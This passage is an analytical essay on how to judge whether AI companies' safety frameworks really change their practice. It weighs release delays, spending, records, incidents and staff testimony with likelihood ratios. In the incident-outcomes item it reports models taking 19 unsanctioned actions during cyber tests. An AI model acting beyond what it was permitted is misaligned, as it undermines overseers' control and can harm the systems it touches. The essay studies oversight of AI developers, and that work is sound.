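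Close surveillance helped but explicit threats didn't, perhaps because a firm that makes a promise to escape a penalty gets what it wants as soon as it makes the promise. A firm that volunteers a promise is more likely to mean it, and inspections then give it a reason to keep the promise when doing so becomes inconvenient.

AI companies have rarely met both conditions, outside surveillance and no explicit threat of fines. They wrote their first frameworks without such a threat, but almost nobody was watching what they did. Since late 2025 they have written separate documents for regulators under threat of fines, and outside surveillance has only just begun. The comparison with the Clean Air Act is loose, because its inspectors have physical emissions to measure and decades of practice. Still, it suggests that evaluators with inside access could matter more than larger fines.

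Customers can help check whether a revision has changed practice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified as meeting international management standards. The firms chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers. Similarly, a bank that buys access to an AI model could test the model's misuse filters, but it would have trouble checking how the developer protects the weights.

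These studies fit Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's finding that diversity measures worked best when an employer had to answer for a concrete goal. They also give an observer reason to expect different things from different AI companies before looking at any particular revision.

### How much one piece of evidence should count

A fact supports the view that a framework constrains a company only if the fact is more likely when the view is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. An observer's odds on the view after learning the fact should equal their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

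Suppose a company's new model has just crossed a capability threshold, and an observer thinks it equally likely that the framework constrains the company and that its revisions are only drafting changes. If the framework is a real constraint, the release has a 40 percent chance of being delayed while engineers finish the safeguards. If the revisions are only drafting changes, there is still a 10 percent chance of a delay that looks the same, because launches are delayed for many reasons.

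The company delays the release. Among 200 such companies, 100 with a real constraint and 100 without, 40 constrained companies and 10 unconstrained ones would have delayed. So 40 of the 50 delays, or 80 percent, come from constrained companies, which raises the odds that this company has a real constraint from 1:1 to 4:1.

| What the observer learns | Chance under real constraint | Chance under mere drafting | Likelihood ratio | Probability of real constraint, starting from 50% |
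|---|---|---|---|---|
| The release slips while safeguards are unfinished | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| The release slips just after a public security failure | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| The new text adds a safety committee | 70% | 70% | 1 | 50% |
| The release is on time | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

Adding a safety committee is not evidence either way, because companies that change their practice and companies that change only their documents are equally likely to add one. A delay after a public security failure is weak evidence that the framework changed practice, since most companies would stop to fix the problem whatever their frameworks required. An on-time release is only weak evidence that the framework does not constrain the company, because a careful company may have finished its safeguards early.

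The result also depends on the starting probability. An observer who took Short and Toffel's finding seriously might give a company with a history of broken promises a 20 percent chance of being constrained, or odds of 1:4. The same delay would then raise the odds to 1:1, or a 50 percent chance.

Evidence from a single source should count once. If a delay is four times as likely when a framework really constrains the developer as when it does not, two independent delays would raise even odds of real constraint to 16:1, or 94 percent. Two newspaper articles about the same announced delay would raise them only to 4:1.

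Nobody knows the true figures for any AI company, so these calculations can't settle a real case. They are useful because doing them requires people to state what they would have expected to see if they were wrong.

### Evidence from strongest to weakest

This ranking is approximate. A well-documented example of a lower kind can be better evidence than a vague example of a higher one.

1. **A release delayed or refused.** This costs a company sales, so it is an expensive way to look careful. But a company may hold back a model that isn't good enough to sell, or that it never meant to release. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.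 Governments can cause delays too. Leading developers were going through a voluntary federal review that summer, and the details weren't public, according to Axios. A delay is most convincing if the company had already set a date and can name the safeguard that wasn't ready.

2. **Spending on safeguards.** Extra computing and engineers' time are real costs, particularly if a company keeps paying them after public attention has moved on. The amount doesn't show whether the safeguards work, though, and a company may have commercial reasons to spend it, such as keeping competitors from stealing its models. Readers can also credit the wrong document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported OpenAI's new monitoring costs and its planned rewrite together. Someone who reads the finished rewrite may assume that it led to the monitoring,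 which came first.

3. **A decision that differs from the earlier plan.** Suppose a schedule from before a revision allows two weeks for outside tests, and the company then allows six. That is good evidence of a change, and the same comparison would reveal a cut from six weeks to two. The original schedules of the projects that OpenAI paused in August would show how much time each one lost. Plans slip for ordinary reasons, however, and a manager who expects a delay can write down an unrealistically early date to make the sacrifice look larger.

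4. **Dated internal records.** These can show whether a company set its standard before or after it saw the test results. They rank below decisions because people can write a careful memo and then ignore it. Staff who expect an auditor may also write for the auditor, as advisers did when they put a business purpose in the minutes of a tax scheme. OpenAI said in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would leave investigators more to read, but much of it would be written to persuade. Few frameworks provide for anyone to check such records routinely. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors.

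5. **Incident outcomes.** Fewer serious failures may mean better safeguards, but the number also depends on how hard people look and what they disclose. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cyber tests, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Only two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. This says little about the two companies' frameworks without knowing how many tests each model took and how difficult they were. Better monitoring can even make a company look worse, because it finds incidents that another company would miss.

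6. **Staff testimony.** Employees know things that outsiders can't see, but they may know only part of the story, and the ones who talk may not be typical.

7. **Wording.** A company can change its text in an afternoon, and either kind of company might do so. A new sentence is therefore weak evidence of current practice, though a precise one can make later evidence easier to interpret.

### What employees told Axios

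The most extensive recent testimony is in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

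The employees' accounts are good evidence that staff are worried, but much weaker evidence about the frameworks, because the employees were mostly describing what they feared executives would do. Mills doesn't report a case in which an executive overruled a framework. The models were also still unreleased, which could mean that the companies' rules were working, or that nobody had yet found a way to make the models usable.

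The companies' replies are also limited as evidence. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) to allow for more security. That delay would be useful evidence if Anthropic gave its length, the original schedule and the rule that required it.

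Anonymous sources can speak more freely, but readers can't tell whether they are the people best placed to know. Worried employees also have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones do. Named sources help with the first problem. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a critic of the AI companies, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He attributed the companies' persistence to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. His remark about seniority makes it less likely that only badly informed staff are worried, but it doesn't show whether a framework changed a decision.

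Interviewers would learn more by asking about particular events. An employee could say which release a threshold affected, what the team had planned before, and who changed the plan. Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's misuse filters is valuable mainly because it gives this kind of detail, even though he helped design the policy he describes. An employee who saw a manager waive a required test could give equally specific evidence that a policy had not changed practice.

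A framework can also influence a company through its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that without a pause, even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave. If he is right, OpenAI may have paused partly to keep its staff. If researchers would have left because the company was ignoring its own rule, then the rule influenced the decision, even though a critic could call keeping staff an ordinary business reason.

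### When no outcome could count against the critics

The critical claim can be made to fit almost any outcome. A critic can say that an on-time release shows the framework is empty, a short delay is publicity, and a long delay is a response to bad press. If the company strengthens a safeguard, the critic can say it was protecting its product. Any of these explanations may be correct in a given case. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to reassure governments and investors before going public, which gave OpenAI a reason to look careful when it released Astra.

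But a critic who always has such an explanation ready can't learn from evidence, including evidence for the critical claim. If a delay is just as likely when a revision changes only the document as when it really constrains the developer, then an on-time release is also just as likely in both cases, so the critic can't cite on-time releases as support.

The remedy is to say beforehand what evidence would count. For example, a critic could agree to accept a case as evidence against the claim if a model crosses a threshold, the company moves an announced launch by at least two weeks, and records from before the launch name the missing safeguard. The blogger thezvi has made a similar commitment about Anthropic, promising to admit being wrong if it ever makes an extended and costly pause. That test is demanding, and the 27 days between OpenAI's finding and Astra's release might not qualify under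 a similar one.

With a test like this, on-time releases can also support the critics. In the invented example, each on-time release after a model crosses a threshold multiplies the odds of real constraint by two-thirds. An observer who began by putting the probability of real constraint at 50 percent would put it at about 12 percent after five such releases, if the cases were independent. The observer should exclude releases of models far from any threshold, because a constrained company would have released those on time too.

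Companies should face the same demand. Their explanation that they revise frameworks because they are learning also fits any outcome, since a company can describe every loosened rule as a lesson. A company could make the explanation testable by stating, before a trial, which results would lead it to tighten a threshold and which to relax one.

### Risky plans that never reach a refusal

A framework may have its largest effect early, by stopping projects before a release is planned. Suppose that a company's product teams consider ten projects in a year. For four of them, the framework would require safeguards that take months to build, so the teams drop those projects at the first meeting. The other six launch on time. The framework has stopped four projects, but an outsider sees only the six on-time releases and concludes that it has no effect.

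Counting only delays can miss early work on safeguards. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with the company's misuse filters, but Anthropic planned them months ahead, and no delay to Opus 4 is known.

A company could exploit this argument by claiming that its framework had prevented any number of dangerous projects that no one can inspect. Refusals may also be absent because staff, under the pressure that Karnofsky described, interpret unclear results as falling below a threshold, so no refusal is required.

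Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose what they did differently because of a commitment. These disclosures would be more credible if they were written when the change happened. When a team drops or changes a project because of the framework, it could record the date, the original plan and the clause responsible. An auditor could then sample these records and interview the people involved.

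Teams might respond by proposing projects they never intended to pursue, so that they could record giving them up. The auditor could check whether anyone had assigned staff or reserved computing time before the team dropped the project. The auditor could also compare the company with a competitor whose framework lacks the clause. If the competitor dropped the same kind of project at about the same time, the clause probably wasn't the reason.
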